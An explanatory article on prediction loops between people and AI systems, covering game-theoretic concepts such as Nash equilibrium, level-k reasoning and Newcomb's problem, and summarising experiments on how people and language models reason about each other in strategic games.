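# Prediction loops between people and AI: when each side's best guess depends on the other's guess about it

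## How does a loop of predictions between a person and an AI arise?

In a prediction loop, each party's prediction of the other depends on what the other predicts about it. Card players and rival shopkeepers have long been in such loops. People now enter them with AI systems because employers, banks and tax offices use software to predict what people will do, and those people try to predict what the software will do. Most of the terms for describing these loops come from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

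An employee filling in an expense claim could pad it with costs she never had. Her employer uses an AI to decide whether to audit each claim. The AI cannot tell a padded claim from an honest one without an audit, so it has to predict whether she padded hers. Padding gains her 50 if the claim is not audited and loses her 100 if it is. An honest claim gains her 0 either way. An audit costs the employer 10 and recovers any padding, while padding that goes undetected costs the employer 50.

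| | She pads | She is honest |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI audits** | employee −100, owner −10 | employee 0, owner −10 |
| **The AI does not audit** | employee +50, owner −50 | employee 0, owner 0 |

Suppose the AI predicts that she will pad her claim. An audit would cost the owner 10 and doing nothing would cost 50, so the AI audits. She predicts the audit and files an honest claim, which gets her 0 instead of the −100 she would get for padding. But an AI that predicts an honest claim has no reason to spend 10 on an audit, so it doesn't audit. Padding would then gain her 50, so she pads, and the loop starts again. It keeps repeating because each choice is sensible given the previous one but removes the reason for making that previous choice.

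A *best response* is the action that does best against what one expects the other side to do. Auditing is the best response to padding, and honesty is the best response to auditing. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others, so nobody gains by changing strategy alone. None of the four cells in the table is a Nash equilibrium, because in each cell one side would do better by switching. If she pads and the AI audits, for example, she would do better to be honest, but if she is honest and the AI audits, the owner would save 10 without the audit. A *mixed strategy* is a choice made at random with fixed probabilities, such as auditing one claim in three. If both sides can use mixed strategies, the game has an equilibrium in which she pads one time in five and the AI audits one time in three. A later section explains these figures.

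The *order* of a belief is the number of minds nested in it. For example, "she will pad the claim" is a first-order belief, and "she thinks I will audit" is a second-order one. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues that classical game theory implicitly gives every player human-style beliefs and desires, and that this assumption does not carry over to machines. The audit example does not need the assumption, because the AI's "belief" can be any forecast its decision depends on, and its "preferences" are its owner's costs.

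The loop keeps going because the table is what game theorists call *common knowledge*: both sides know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. An employee who didn't know what an audit costs couldn't work out when the AI would stop auditing, and her reasoning would stop after a step or two.

The last term is *fixed point*, which means a prediction that is still correct after everyone has reacted to it. "She will certainly pad" is not a fixed point, because the AI would audit her and she would then be honest. "She will certainly be honest" is not one either, because the AI would skip the audit and she would then pad. In this game, only a forecast stated as a probability can be a fixed point.

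### Loops that settle and loops that do not

The audit example has no stable outcome without randomising, because the two sides want opposite things. The owner gains when the audit and the padding coincide, and the person doing the padding gains when they don't. With different interests, the loop would take a different form.

Suppose a person and an AI assistant are working on the same document. The assistant must save a draft in one of two shared folders, Reports or Drafts, and the person must choose one folder to look in, without either messaging the other. Both gain 10 if they choose the same folder and nothing otherwise. If she expects the assistant to use Drafts, she looks there, and if the assistant predicts that she will look there, it saves the file there. Each further guess about the other's guess supports the same choice. The same reasoning applies to Reports, so the game has two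 equilibria in which both sides choose the same folder with certainty. It also has a third, worse equilibrium in which each side picks at random and they match half the time. Reasoning further about the other side does not help them choose among these equilibria, because it supports whichever folder they started from. Game theorists call this the equilibrium selection problem, and *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* describes it as a major explanatory challenge for the mathematical theory. In practice, something other than the payoffs usually settles the choice, such as which folder the two used last time.

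Some loops settle on their own. For example, a woman might book a car every morning through an AI dispatcher. Her best response is to come down six minutes late, plus half of however late she expects the car to be. The dispatcher's best response is to send the car half as late as it predicts she will be. If she expects a punctual car, she comes down six minutes late. A dispatcher that predicts this sends the car three minutes late. If she predicts that in turn, she comes down 7.5 minutes late, the dispatcher sends the car 3.75 minutes late, and she comes down 7.875 minutes late. Her lateness approaches eight minutes and the car's approaches four. At those values neither side changes, because half of eight is four, and six plus half of four is eight. Any other starting guess leads to the same values, because each reaction is only half as large as the change that caused it. In the audit, by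 contrast, a slight change in what one side expects can make the other switch to the opposite action.

Weather forecasting mostly avoids these difficulties, because a forecast of rain does not change whether it rains. However, Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, points out that climate forecasts shape policies, which affect later weather. This happens because people read the forecasts and act on them.

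A loop arises only when each side acts on a forecast of the other and each forecast takes the other side's forecast into account. Predicting a person is not enough. For *General Social Agents* (2025), researchers had AI agents play four new strategic games and recorded the results before collecting any data from human players. Agents whose prompts drew on theories of strategic reasoning came at least 53% closer to the human choices than a plain model did, on a standard measure of the distance between two distributions. The human players were trying to outthink someone, but the prediction still ran in one direction because they did not consider the AI's forecast when they chose. The same would be true in the expense office if the employee had never heard of audits. The AI would forecast from her past claims, and its forecast would be right or wrong much as the meteorologist's is. The prediction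 would also run in one direction if the AI audited every claim above 200 regardless of what it expected, because she would be predicting a fixed rule and would claim 199.

### Holmes and Moriarty

The problem is older than game theory. The economist Oskar Morgenstern described it in his 1928 thesis *Wirtschaftsprognose* ("economic forecasting") to argue that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible. His example comes from Arthur Conan Doyle's story "The Final Problem". Sherlock Holmes has boarded a train from London to Dover, from where he can escape to the Continent. As it pulls out, he sees Professor Moriarty, who means to kill him, on the platform. Moriarty can hire a special train and overtake him. The only stop on the way is Canterbury. If Holmes is going to ride through to Dover, Moriarty should wait for him there, so Holmes should get out at Canterbury. But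 Moriarty can work that out too and stop at Canterbury, in which case Holmes should stay on the train, and so on indefinitely.

In 1928 Morgenstern had no solution to this. According to Carter's *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes* (1988), he suggested that the whole trip was unnecessary because the loser could be determined before the start. He and the mathematician John von Neumann returned to the story and solved the problem in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the book that founded game theory. They gave Moriarty 100 for catching Holmes at either station, 0 if he rides on to Dover while Holmes gets out at Canterbury, and −50 if he stops at Canterbury while Holmes escapes to the Continent. Holmes's payoffs are the same numbers with the sign reversed.

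Scientific American's *The Game Theory Hidden in the Mind of Sherlock Holmes* goes through the calculation. Let *p* be the probability that Holmes rides to Dover. Holmes's expected payoff is −100*p* if Moriarty goes to Dover, and 50*p* − 100(1 − *p*), or 150*p* − 100, if Moriarty stops at Canterbury. The two are equal at *p* = 0.4, where Holmes expects −40 wherever Moriarty goes, so Moriarty can't gain by choosing one station over the other. If Holmes flipped a fair coin instead and Moriarty knew it, Moriarty would go to Dover and Holmes's expected payoff would drop to −50. By the same reasoning, Moriarty should go to Dover with probability 0.6. With these strategies, Holmes has a 48% chance of being caught, a 16% chance of reaching the Continent and a 36% chance of being left alive in England.

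In Conan Doyle's version, Holmes gets out at Canterbury and watches Moriarty's train go by. Von Neumann and Morgenstern remarked in a footnote that Conan Doyle had replaced a 60% probability with certainty, and that Holmes was "as good as 48% dead" when his train left Victoria Station. Carter finds the footnote extraordinary, because 48% is Holmes's chance of dying, calculated before the journey, and he ends the journey either alive or dead. The story describes one of the outcomes that the theory allows. Carter seems right. Holmes also shouldn't always get out at Canterbury just because it has the higher probability, since Moriarty could then predict his choice and wait for him there.

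### When one party is an AI

Holmes and Moriarty are evenly matched, and neither can observe the other's thinking. Most of game theory was developed with such players in mind. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) points out that game theory's theorems still hold when the players are AI agents, but that the examples people have in mind affect which questions they ask. One question that rarely came up before is what happens when a player can run a copy of its opponent.

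An AI's behaviour follows from its code, so others can sometimes predict it reliably, with some effort, by reading the code or running a copy in a simulated environment (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, 2024). Suppose the employee gets a copy of the auditing AI. She can feed it a padded claim, see whether it calls for an audit, and trim the claim until it passes. She learns exactly what the real AI will do if it follows a fixed rule, but perhaps only how often it calls for audits if it decides by drawing a random number. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of a robot that plays rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each. Knowing those odds doesn't help its opponent, but an opponent who could also predict the robot's random numbers would win every game. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) notes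 that an AI may be unable to tell whether it is in a simulation if the simulated setting is close enough to the usual one, in which case the employee's trial run and her real claim would look the same to the auditing AI.

Nobody can run a copy of the employee, so the AI has at best a statistical model of people like her. But an AI can change in ways that she does not, which can make it hard to predict. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) raises the possibility of agents that gain an advantage by choosing not to store new data, or that change their own preferences partway through a game because acting on the new preferences will better satisfy the original ones.

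Training does not remove the regress either. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google, describes "consistent mutual prediction" as a central problem in the theory of agents that learn alongside other agents. It points out that methods in which an agent allows for the other side's learning often assume that the other side is not doing the same. Two AIs built on the same base model can each use themselves as evidence about the other, a partial shortcut that a person facing an AI mostly lacks.

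Which side predicts better may matter a good deal. In *Mutual Prediction in Human-AI Coevolution*, Loewith (2025) hypothesizes that mutual prediction is a defining factor in what kind of relationship two entities form, how power is divided between them and how stable the relationship is. People have generally had a better model of the animals, plants and tools they live with than the other way round. On this view, AI is the first thing that may come to predict people better than they predict it. Loewith places past, present and imagined relationships on a scale of predictive ability that runs from simple rules to a speculative form of mind-reading. This remains a hypothesis, but the audit example shows how the part about power could work. If the AI could predict the employee's choice without error, and she knew it, she would expect an audit whenever she padded, and only then. She would therefore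 be honest, and the loop would end with the owner's best outcome, honesty without having to pay for audits.

Real systems are far from error-free, but some predict people rather well. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, trained and tested a language model called Chiron on data that include 1.4 million human decisions and 78 social science experiments. Chiron predicted individuals' behaviour more accurately than leading general-purpose models, by up to 28.4% in relative terms. This comparison is only between models, so it doesn't show how well a human judge would have done.

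*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) used existing records of 411 people playing 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 kinds of simple bot, and had language models play the same bots under matched conditions. The strongest models won more often than the people did, and beat more complex bots. To find out why, the study used an automated search for short programs that reproduce each group's play. The program that best fitted Gemini 2.5 Pro kept a more elaborate model of the opponent than the one that best fitted the humans. Every bot had patterns that a careful player could fully exploit, so the result concerns skill at spotting patterns. It does not show that the models would have outguessed a person who was trying to outguess them.

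There is less evidence on how well people predict AI, and it concerns an older model. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people tried to predict how GPT-4 would answer altered versions of a question. They were right 61% of the time, and 63% of the time after reading the model's explanations of itself, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Accuracy on expense audits might be quite different, but at 63%, an employee who pads her claim whenever she expects no audit would lose about 5 per padded claim on average. She would have to be right two-thirds of the time to break even.

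## How many steps ahead do people and language models think about each other?

The loop in the audit example has no last step, but people thinking through such a loop stop somewhere, and predicting them requires knowing where. Economists have mostly studied this with a guessing game. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the group's average wins a prize.

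If the other players pick at random, their average will be about 50, so the best guess is two-thirds of that, or 33.3. If they all work that out and guess 33.3, the best guess is 22.2. The next steps give 14.8 and 9.9, and the guesses keep shrinking towards 0. At 0 the best guess stops changing, because two-thirds of 0 is 0. Everyone guessing 0 is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

*Level-k reasoning* is a model of players who stop along the way. A level-0 player does not reason about the others at all. A level-1 player best-responds to level-0 players, a level-2 player best-responds to level-1 players, and so on. In the guessing game, a level-k player guesses 50 × (2/3)^k. (A player's own guess also moves the average, but in a large group the effect is too small to matter.)

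The audit would be a poor test of how many steps ahead someone thinks. Suppose a level-0 employee files an honest claim. A level-1 AI then skips the audit, a level-2 employee pads the claim, a level-3 AI audits, and a level-4 employee is honest again. An honest claim therefore wouldn't show whether the employee had thought zero steps ahead or four. In the guessing game, each level leads to a different number, so a guess gives a clue to the reasoning behind it.

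### How far people go

Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, had 67 people play the two-thirds game in four groups, for four rounds with a prize of 20 German marks (about $13) in each. The average guess in the first round was 36.7. Almost half of the guesses were close to 33 (one step) or 22 (two steps), with few in between, and at most a tenth were at the third step or beyond. The best guess was about 25, so people who stopped at the second step did well. Nobody chose the equilibrium guess of 0, which would have lost.

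Guesses then fell from round to round, with each group's median starting between 28 and 35 and ending between 3 and 10. Nagel found little sign that players were learning to think further ahead. For the later rounds she counted steps from the previous round's average instead of from 50, and two steps remained the most common depth. The guesses fell because the starting point fell. Players mostly seemed to correct themselves. Someone who had aimed too high in one round aimed lower in the next, relative to the latest average, and someone who had aimed too low aimed higher. About 73% of the choices she examined fitted this rule. A group can get close to an equilibrium this way without anyone in it reasoning more deeply.

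In level-k reasoning, a level-5 player would assume that everyone else is at level 4, although hardly anyone is. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) replaced this assumption in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*. In their model, a player who thinks *k* steps ahead expects to meet a mixture of people who think fewer steps. She estimates their relative numbers correctly but overlooks anyone who thinks *k* or more steps ahead. The share of players who think *k* steps follows a Poisson distribution, e^(−τ)τ^k/k!, where τ is the average number of steps.

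In the cognitive hierarchy model, if players take an average of 1.5 steps, about 22% take none, 33% take one, 25% take two and 13% take three. A two-step player then expects 40% of the others to have taken no steps and 60% to have taken one. Their average guess would be 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, so she guesses 26.7, while a level-2 player guesses 22.2. A three-step player guesses 23.9. Further steps hardly change the guess, which levels off just above 22, because most of the other players have stopped early. A level-10 player, by contrast, would guess 0.9.

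Camerer and his co-authors estimated the average number of steps for 24 sets of guessing-game results, including these:

| Group | Average guess | Estimated average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | 37.9 | 1.0 |
| 80-year-olds | 37.0 | 1.1 |
| US high school students | 32.5 | 1.6 |
| Economics PhDs | 27.4 | 2.3 |
| Portfolio managers | 24.3 | 2.8 |
| Newspaper readers who entered a contest | 23.0 | 3.0 |
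| Game theorists | 19.1 | 3.7 |

Some of these groups were small (20 chief executives and 16 economists), so the order of neighbouring rows means little. But the estimates for other kinds of game were similar, with a median of 1.55 steps. Camerer and colleagues suggest 1.5 as a working figure for new games. The model also fitted the results better than Nash equilibrium did in all five other sets of games they tried.

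Another game gives similar results. Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for, and a player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other also gets a bonus. A level-0 player asks for 20, a level-1 player for 19, a level-2 player for 18, and so on. According to *General Social Agents*, the economists who devised the game concluded from three versions of it that people were a mix of levels 0 to 3, plus some who chose at random.

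Both models need an assumption about level-0 (non-strategic) players, usually that their guesses are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and so average 50. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) checked this assumption by using messages between teammates to uncover their reasoning. Players' beliefs about the average level-0 guess centred on much the same value as in an earlier study but varied more from person to person. The level-0 guesses themselves were closer to an even spread than in that study.

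A player who guesses 33 may not have reasoned any further, or she may have reasoned all the way to 0 and expected the others not to. A two-player version of the game helps to separate these explanations. With only two guesses, two-thirds of the average is always closer to the lower one, so 0 can never lose. *The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) uses records in which only 11.9% of students chose 0, as did 37.7% of people recruited at conferences on decision-making. Many people therefore miss the answer even when they don't have to predict anyone.

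### What people expect from a language model

People also adjust their guesses to what they expect of their opponents. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which people guessed lower against graduate students than against undergraduates. In the paper's own experiment, run in April 2024, 72 students played the two-thirds game in groups of three for a prize of £3, which tied winners would share. Each student played first against two other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude, which the instructions described as advanced language models. Nobody learned any results until the end.

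The average guess was 29 against people and 23 against the models. Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about four times in a thousand (p = 0.004). Half of the students guessed lower against the models, by 18.2 on average. Another 37.7% guessed higher, by 7.3 on average, and the rest didn't change their guess. Much of the shift came from students who guessed 0, as three did against people and 11 did against the models. Without the zeros, the averages were 30.5 and 27.2, and the evidence for a difference was weaker (p = 0.060).

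Strong reasoners seem to have driven the shift. Barak and Costa-Gomes counted students as strong reasoners if they had found the answer in at least one two-player game, could pick a winning number when they saw everyone else's, and had acted consistently with their own predictions of other players. About 36% of these students guessed 0 against the models, compared with 10% of the rest. The comparison is shaky because it includes fewer than 20 strong reasoners (the paper gives inconsistent counts) and the p-value is 0.066.

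Of the 11 students who guessed 0 against the models, six said the models would be able to reason their way to 0. Four said they expected the models to cooperate so that everyone would share the prize. This second reason is odd, because the players would also share the prize if they all picked 25 or any other number. But 0 is the only number from which no player could gain by switching, so these four had apparently found the equilibrium too.

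Practice may explain part of the gap, since every student played against people before playing against the models. In one of the four sessions, the game against people was the first task. Without that session, the gap in average guesses shrinks to 4.1 and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.153). The share of zero guesses still rises from 5.6% to 16.7%, and the evidence for that rise is somewhat stronger (p = 0.066).

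The students who expected equilibrium play were wrong. The researchers had given the same game to GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 two months earlier, and both had answered 50, the level-0 guess. Claude's explanation was that 50 balanced the risk of guessing too high against the risk of guessing too low. The students still won, because any guess below 50 beats two opponents who both guess 50. A student who guessed 0 brought the average down to 33.3 and the target to 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50. She won the whole £3, which she had expected to share. The same kind of mistake would matter more in the audit example, where an employee who overestimated the AI would be deterred by audits that would not happen.

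### How models adjust to people

Later models play differently. In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025) gave the two-thirds game to 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One prompt described the opponents as humans, another as other AI models, and a third as "AI models like you". Each model answered each prompt 50 times. The table shows the median guesses for some of the models.

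| Model | Against humans | Against other AIs | Against AIs "like you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 15 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 9 | 7.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 21.8 | 0 | 0 |

The first three models guess almost exactly at levels 0, 1 and 2, whoever the opponent is. But 21 of the 28 models guessed lower against AIs than against humans, typically guessing 20 against humans and 0 against AIs. Twelve of these 21 had a median of 0 for both AI prompts: o1, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, three sizes of GPT-5, three Gemini 2.5 models and Claude Haiku 4.5. The other nine were versions of GPT-4 and larger Claude models.

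Kim calls this pattern self-awareness and concludes that the models see themselves as more rational than people, but the guesses are weak evidence for this. Camerer and his co-authors report that groups of people usually average between 20 and 35 in this game, which puts the winning number between about 13 and 23. A guess of 20 against people is therefore good play. The models could have guessed 0 against AIs because they learned the common association between computers and perfect logic from their training text. Adding the words "like you" lowered the guesses by only about one more point on average, and Kim acknowledges that the results may depend on the wording of the prompts.

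These results also show that the students' reasoning left out the model's prediction of them. Suppose a student now guesses 0 because she expects a recent model to play the equilibrium. If the model's prompt mentions human opponents, it will probably guess about 20, and she would be wrong again, this time because she predicted how the model plays in general rather than how it plays when it expects human opponents.

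Getting a model to play like a person is a different problem from getting it to play well against people. Trencsenyi and colleagues tried the former in the two-player game with Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They gave the models roles such as student or expert, sometimes with a full biography, and asked them what such a person would do. With the most elaborate set-up, Haiku's average depth came within 0.02 levels of the human average. The same additions tended to move Sonnet, the stronger model, further from the human average.

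### Ten steps deep, if someone gives the depth

The guessing game is so well known that a model may have learned the answers from its training data. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) therefore uses less familiar games in which each depth of reasoning, up to nine or ten, leads to a different action. In one, two players each ask for an amount from 50 to 70. Each player receives the amount she asks for, plus a bonus of 24 if her request is exactly two less than the other's, or 8 if it is exactly one less. A level-0 player asks for 70, a level-1 player for 68, and so on down to 50 at level 10. In a five-player game, the right answers run 20, 17, 14, 11 and then jump to 18, so a model can't succeed just by subtracting 3 each time.

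One study tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B. When the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasoned, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek chose exactly the right action in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the game. Sonnet did so in 41% to 54% of trials, but it was within one level of the right answer at least 91% of the time. Beyond level 4, it tended to stop one step early, although the individual steps in its written reasoning were correct. Zhang and Sarkar put the limit of human subjects in earlier experiments at about four levels.

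In some games, the models did much worse when they had to work out the opponent's depth for themselves from 30 of its past moves. Even when those moves contained little randomness, accuracy was only 55% to 66% in the five-player game, 10% to 18% in an auction, and below 3% in a bargaining game, compared with 81% to 91% in the game with requests from 50 to 70. The models did better in trials where their written reasoning mentioned that the opponent was reasoning about them. Sonnet mentioned this in only 6% of trials, and its accuracy was 40% in those trials and 19% in the others.

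This second test is closer to a real prediction loop, because opponents don't usually say how many steps ahead they are thinking. A model that can follow ten steps still has to infer that the person it faces will probably take one or two.

### Whether models adjust as they play

A player who misjudges the other side at first can correct the mistake later. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested whether six Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, do this. Teo ran the two-thirds game for only one round. Larger models mostly guessed lower, but the largest almost always answered 44.44, the result of starting from 100 instead of 50 and taking two-thirds twice.

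The evidence about change over time comes from a ten-round public goods game in which four players each receive 20 tokens per round and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 to every player, so the group receives 1.6 but the contributor gets back only 0.4. In the human data Teo used, people started by contributing about half their tokens, then gave about 0.91 fewer each round. For models of every size, average contributions rose slightly. The largest model nearly always gave its usual amount in the last round, even when the prompt pointed out that it was the last.

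The same model did adjust when Teo told it what the others were contributing on average, but it did not seem to revise its expectations as the game went on. Teo concludes that such models use the same level of reasoning throughout a given type of game. This is plausible for the models tested, but they come from one older family, and a contribution may reflect generosity as much as depth of reasoning. Teo also mentions a benchmark in which stronger models do stop cooperating in the final round.

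Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, compared how people and models adapt in rock-paper-scissors against two bots. The first bot repeated its own move after a win and copied its opponent's last move after a loss. The second copied its opponent's last move after a win and repeated its own after a loss. On average, people finished 2.0 wins ahead of the first bot and 6.4 ahead of the second. Six models (GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5, Claude 3.7, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1) finished 4.5 wins ahead of the first but 6.4 behind the second. DeepSeek-R1, which is built for step-by-step reasoning, finished 20 wins behind the second bot. Newer models may have closed this gap, since the strongest ones in the study by Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues won more often than people did against 15 kinds of bot.

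In all these experiments, at least one side can't react to the other. The bots' rules never change, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 had given their answers before the students played, and Kim's models had no opponents. *BehaviorBench* (2026) observes that most studies of strategic play by language models set them against other models, and that few use human play. Its own guessing-game test uses records of past human games, so the people can't react to the model. Zheng and colleagues note that some researchers have paired models with live human players in repeated games. But the measurements of how many steps ahead each side thinks come from settings where at least one side can't adjust. They show what each side expects of the other, but give little evidence of how the two would end up playing if both kept adjusting.

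### Acting as if the AI already knows

Some people treat their own choice as something a predictor has already foreseen, which level-k reasoning does not cover. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A player can take one or both of two boxes. The first always holds a small sum. The second holds a larger sum if a predictor has forecast that she will take only that box, and nothing if it has forecast that she will take both. The contents can't change after the forecast, so taking both boxes brings in more than taking only the second, whatever the second holds. But if the predictor is usually right, people who take only the second box usually get the larger sum, while people who take both usually get only the small one.

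In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) tested Newcomb's problem with 1,305 people in four studies. The first box held $1, and the second held $3 or nothing. In Study 1, 41% of people took only the second box ("one-boxing") when they thought an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26% when a random wheel had decided the contents. In Study 2, 42% to 45% did so with an AI and 15.3% with a random generator. Across both studies, an AI predictor multiplied the odds of one-boxing by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70).

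The AI made no real predictions. In Study 1, the program always put $3 in the second box, so everyone who left the first box gave up a dollar and gained nothing by it. Some participants in Study 2 first chatted with GPT-4.1, which asked about their decisions and then said it knew what they would do. The chat made no difference to their choices.

Belief in the AI's accuracy is not enough to explain why people take one box. Suppose a person treats her choice as a sign of what the AI has predicted, and thinks the AI is right with probability *q*. She expects 3*q* dollars from taking one box and 1 + 3(1 − *q*) from taking both, so one box is better only if *q* is above two-thirds. People in Study 2 put the AI's accuracy at 62% to 63% on average, below that threshold. Some individuals will have put it above two-thirds, but one-boxers and two-boxers gave similar estimates. Naito and Shirado suggest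 that people also differ in how far they see their action as linked to the prediction. Lack of knowledge about AI does not seem to explain the choice either, since people who scored higher on AI literacy were more likely to take one box.

The effect also occurs when a human makes the prediction. Study 3 used imagined situations, such as a company that makes job offers only to candidates it predicts will not interview elsewhere. People chose the equivalent of one box in 26.7% of cases when an AI made the prediction, 36.6% when a human expert did, and 10.6% when there was no prediction. An employee who reasoned this way about the expense AI might file an honest claim because she would take padding it as a sign that an audit was coming, even if the AI could not predict what she would do.

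Study 4 repeated the box game for five rounds and showed people the prediction after each one. For half of the participants, the program always predicted that they would take only the second box, and for the other half, that they would take both. Its overall accuracy still rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, because people adapted to the predictions. Naito and Shirado describe this as a self-fulfilling prophecy. The whole rise came from the group predicted to take both boxes. Their second box was always empty, so taking it alone paid nothing, and more of them learned to take both. In the last round, 30.6% of them still took only the empty box.

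The difference between the two groups makes sense in terms of fixed points. If the program predicts that a person will take both boxes, her best response is to take both, which makes the prediction correct. If it predicts that she will take one, she still does better by taking both, for $4 instead of $3, which makes the prediction wrong. But in that second group, the share of people taking one box stayed about the same over the five rounds, so many of them kept giving up the extra dollar.

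## What is gained and lost by stopping the recursion at a fixed depth?

Most people stop after a step or two of reasoning about each other, and few of them decide where to stop. But the designer of a program that predicts a person who is also predicting the program must choose how many layers of belief to include, and each layer takes more computing time. In some situations one layer provides most of the gain in accuracy, while in others, including the expense audit, the prediction keeps changing however many layers the designer adds.

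### Beliefs inside beliefs

The usual starting point is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, which describes a planning problem for a single agent under uncertainty. It specifies the possible states of the world, the available actions, how actions change the state, what the agent can observe and what it gains. In a standard example, an agent faces two doors, one hiding a prize and the other a tiger. It gains 10 if it opens the door with the prize and loses 100 if it opens the door with the tiger. It can also listen for a growl, and it hears the growl from the correct door 85% of the time. Listening reduces its total by 1. The agent keeps a probability for each position of the tiger and updates these probabilities after every growl. With one move left, it should open a door only if it is at least 90% sure that the tiger is behind the other one.

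Now suppose someone else is playing at the same doors, and the tiger moves to a random side whenever either player opens one. The agent could treat the other player as noise, for example by assuming a 20% chance each turn that they open a door. It would then trust old growls less, whatever the other player was doing. It can do better by working out when the other player is likely to open a door, which depends on what that player has heard.

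*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) extended the method to cover this. In its *interactive POMDP*, a state combines the state of the physical world with a model of the other agent. The model can be very simple, such as a fixed frequency for each action. It can also give the other agent beliefs, preferences and rational choices, and those beliefs can include a model of the first agent. Neither agent can observe or directly alter the other's beliefs, so each has to infer them from what happens.

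A level-0 auditing AI would estimate from past claims how common padding is, without modeling why employees pad. A level-1 AI considers several kinds of level-0 employee, all of whom treat audits as a fixed risk, and uses an employee's claims to infer which kind she is. A level-2 AI also considers level-1 employees, who know that the AI learns from past claims. Such an employee might file honest claims for months to lower the AI's estimate, then pad a large one. A level-1 AI would not anticipate this, because every employee it models treats audits as a fixed risk.

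In general, a level-*l* agent holds models of the other side at every level up to *l* − 1, along with simple models that don't reason. The recursion ends at level 0 because a level-0 agent needs no model of anyone. A level-*l* agent is more flexible than one using level-k reasoning because it spreads its probabilities over several levels and revises them as it watches the other side.

Revising beliefs takes a lot of computation because, after each move, the agent has to estimate what the other side did, what it then observed, and how that changed its beliefs, including its beliefs about the agent. If the agent considers *M* models at each level, solving a level-*l* problem means solving on the order of *M*^*l* ordinary POMDPs. With ten models per level, that is about 100 at level 2 and 100,000 at level 5. Even one ordinary POMDP with a fixed number of moves is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least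 as hard as any problem solvable with memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. No algorithm solves every POMDP with an unlimited number of moves.

Sampling makes the computation manageable, though each layer still multiplies the work. In *Nested Reasoning About Autonomous Agents Using Probabilistic Programs*, Seaman, van de Meent and Wingate (2018) simulated a chaser searching for a runner on a map of Bremen. The chaser imagines routes the runner might take to avoid being seen by a simpler, naive chaser who heads for a random place. For each of the *K* routes that the real chaser considers, the program samples *L* routes for the runner, which makes *K* × *L* in all.

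In return, the designer gets an answer in cases where a Nash equilibrium doesn't provide one. One is the equilibrium selection problem. Another, as Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi point out, is when an opponent isn't playing her part in the equilibrium, since an equilibrium strategy doesn't specify how to respond to her. Their agent chooses the best response to whatever it expects the other side to do.

### When the first step is enough

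Suppose a user has two drafts of a report, one with a summary and the other with a summary and charts. She asks her assistant to open "the one with the summary". A literal listener takes this to mean only that the draft has a summary. Both do, so it gives each draft a probability of 1/2.

A listener who reasons one step further considers what she would have said for each draft. Suppose she could also have said "the one with the charts", and that she uses each phrase in proportion to how likely it is to lead a literal listener to the right draft. If she wants the plain draft, only the summary phrase can work, so she always uses it. If she wants the draft with charts, the summary phrase works half the time and the charts phrase always works, so she uses them with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. The two drafts are equally likely beforehand, so when she says "summary", the probability that she wants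 the plain draft is 1/(1 + 1/3), or 3/4.

In the next round, the user expects this cleverer listener. It would take the summary phrase to mean the draft with charts only a quarter of the time, so she uses the phrase for that draft less often.

| Rounds of reasoning | Chance that a user who wants the charts says "summary" | Listener's probability for the plain draft after "summary" |
|---|---|---|
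| 0 | not considered | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 1/5 | 5/6 |
| 3 | 1/7 | 7/8 |

The listener's probability approaches 1. The first round adds 1/4, as much as all the later rounds combined could add. Only the first round affects which draft the assistant opens, because the plain draft is the better guess from then on.

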